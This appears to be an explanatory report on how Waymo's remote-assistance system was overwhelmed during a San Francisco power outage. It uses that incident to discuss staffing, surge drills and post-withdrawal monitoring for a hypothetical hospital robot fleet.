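Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission a fuller account in January. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and agents fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

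Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, totaling at least 53 hours. Some were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The 96 percent includes cars that moved off after an agent replied, so it is not the share that resumed driving without help.

A few weeks after the filing, Waymo told Senator Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but according to the filing, a car that had asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited for it. An average over all requests can therefore hide a type of request that does stop the car, and a power cut produces that type in hundreds of cars at once.

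Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, and also that the company said its remote assistance was overwhelmed. In its filing, Waymo mentions only the volume of requests. The difference affects the remedy, because adding remote agents would not help cars that cannot contact them.

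Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems largely right. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. The company had kept a rule from when its fleet was small without checking what would happen if hundreds of cars followed it at once, and human oversight contributed to blocking the streets.

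### When the requests come together

The hospital fleet could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its operator spends only two hours a month on interventions, which take 90 seconds each on average. Suppose a power cut stops the lifts, and 15 of the 20 robots call for help at once. If the operator answers them one at a time, the average wait is ten and a half minutes and the longest is 21. With five operators, the longest wait would be three minutes, but a workload of two hours a month would not suggest that five are needed.

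The problem gets worse if the robots soon need help again. Suppose each one gets stuck at another door ten minutes after the operator frees it. If none had to wait for help, the 15 robots would make about 78 calls an hour, but one operator can answer only 40. The queue grows until more than half the robots are standing still. If the company sent eight of them back to their docks, the other seven would make about 37 calls an hour, which the operator could just manage.

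A power cut, a fire alarm or a bad software update also removes the usual advantage of a large pool of operators, because every machine has the same trouble at once. An evaluator should therefore ask for the largest number of machines that have ever waited at the same time and the longest wait, as well as the average request rate.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so agents who deal with each car separately may free one that has nowhere to go. Someone has to see the whole street and decide which car moves first.

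Companies can prepare for a surge in requests by reducing how many requests their machines send or how many machines are at work. Waymo has done some of each. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can act sooner, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In its letter to Senator Markey, Zoox says it monitors its remote staff's workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when staff are stretched.

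Having the machine ask for confirmation less often also removes a protection. Before a company drops a confirmation request, it should check how often the operator's answer differed from what the machine was about to do. Suppose the machine was about to go in 10,000 cases and operators said "go" in 9,990 of them. If replay shows that going would have been harmless in the other ten, the request was mostly causing delay. If going would have caused a collision in some of the ten, the company needs better software or more operators before it drops the request.

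In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand evidence that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports a proposal to require companies to take part in emergency simulations. The case for such measures grew stronger on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars got caught in gridlock around San Francisco's holiday celebrations, because a fix for dark traffic lights does not help much with a crowd. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes the mayor's request for state standards covering major events and emergencies.

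A hospital can run an inexpensive drill on a quiet evening by having staff make every robot call for help at once. Staff can then measure how long each robot waits and check whether any blocks a door that people would need in a fire.

### What to monitor after operators leave

When an operator steps in to prevent a failure, the intervention also records that the system nearly failed. That record ends once the operators are withdrawn, and a month with no interventions could then mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody was there to see it. The company needs other measures, and should start collecting them while the operators are still at work.

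The robots' own sensors can supply some of these measures. They can log bumper contacts, sudden stops for people, passes too close to a bed, and doors that took several attempts. The evaluator can then test these measures against the interventions that replay found to have prevented harm. If the sensor log flags all four cases in month 6, it may be a fair substitute for an operator's judgement, though four is a small number. If it flags only two, the company would miss half of such cases by relying on the log alone.

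Sensor logs, like requests for help, can miss problems that the robot does not detect. A robot that does not detect a glass door, for example, will not record passing close to it. People should therefore also review randomly chosen deliveries, including ones that raised no alarm. Watching 80 complete deliveries a month would take about 27 hours at normal speed. If a problem affects 1 delivery in 100, a sample of 80 has a 55 percent chance of including at least one affected delivery, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance.

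Nurses are best placed to notice some failures, such as medicine arriving late or a robot they had to push out of the way. They may stop reporting these failures if nothing changes, so the hospital should also ask them regularly. Police in California now have a formal way to report what they see on the road. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since July officers can issue a notice when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

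The company can also bring operators back for a random sample of deliveries. If they watch one in 20, they will see 200 deliveries a month and, at month 6's rate, step in about four times. A large rise in interventions would show within a few weeks, but a modest one would take many months to distinguish from chance.

Someone has to decide beforehand what results would send the fleet back to the previous stage. One injury should be enough for at least a pause. For lesser events, the limit should allow for ordinary variation. If the robots get stuck ten times a month on average, a count of 18 or more would happen by chance in only about 1 month in 70, so 18 is a reasonable limit. A limit of 12 would be reached by chance every few months, and hospital staff would soon learn to ignore it.

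Robots can also perform worse without any change to their software. Once operators leave, their corrections stop reaching the training data, while the hospital keeps buying new beds, moving furniture and closing corridors for repairs, so a fleet that was ready may not be ready months later. Returning to full monitoring for a week after each major software update or building change would catch some of these problems and give the remaining operators the practice they need if the fleet has to go back a stage.
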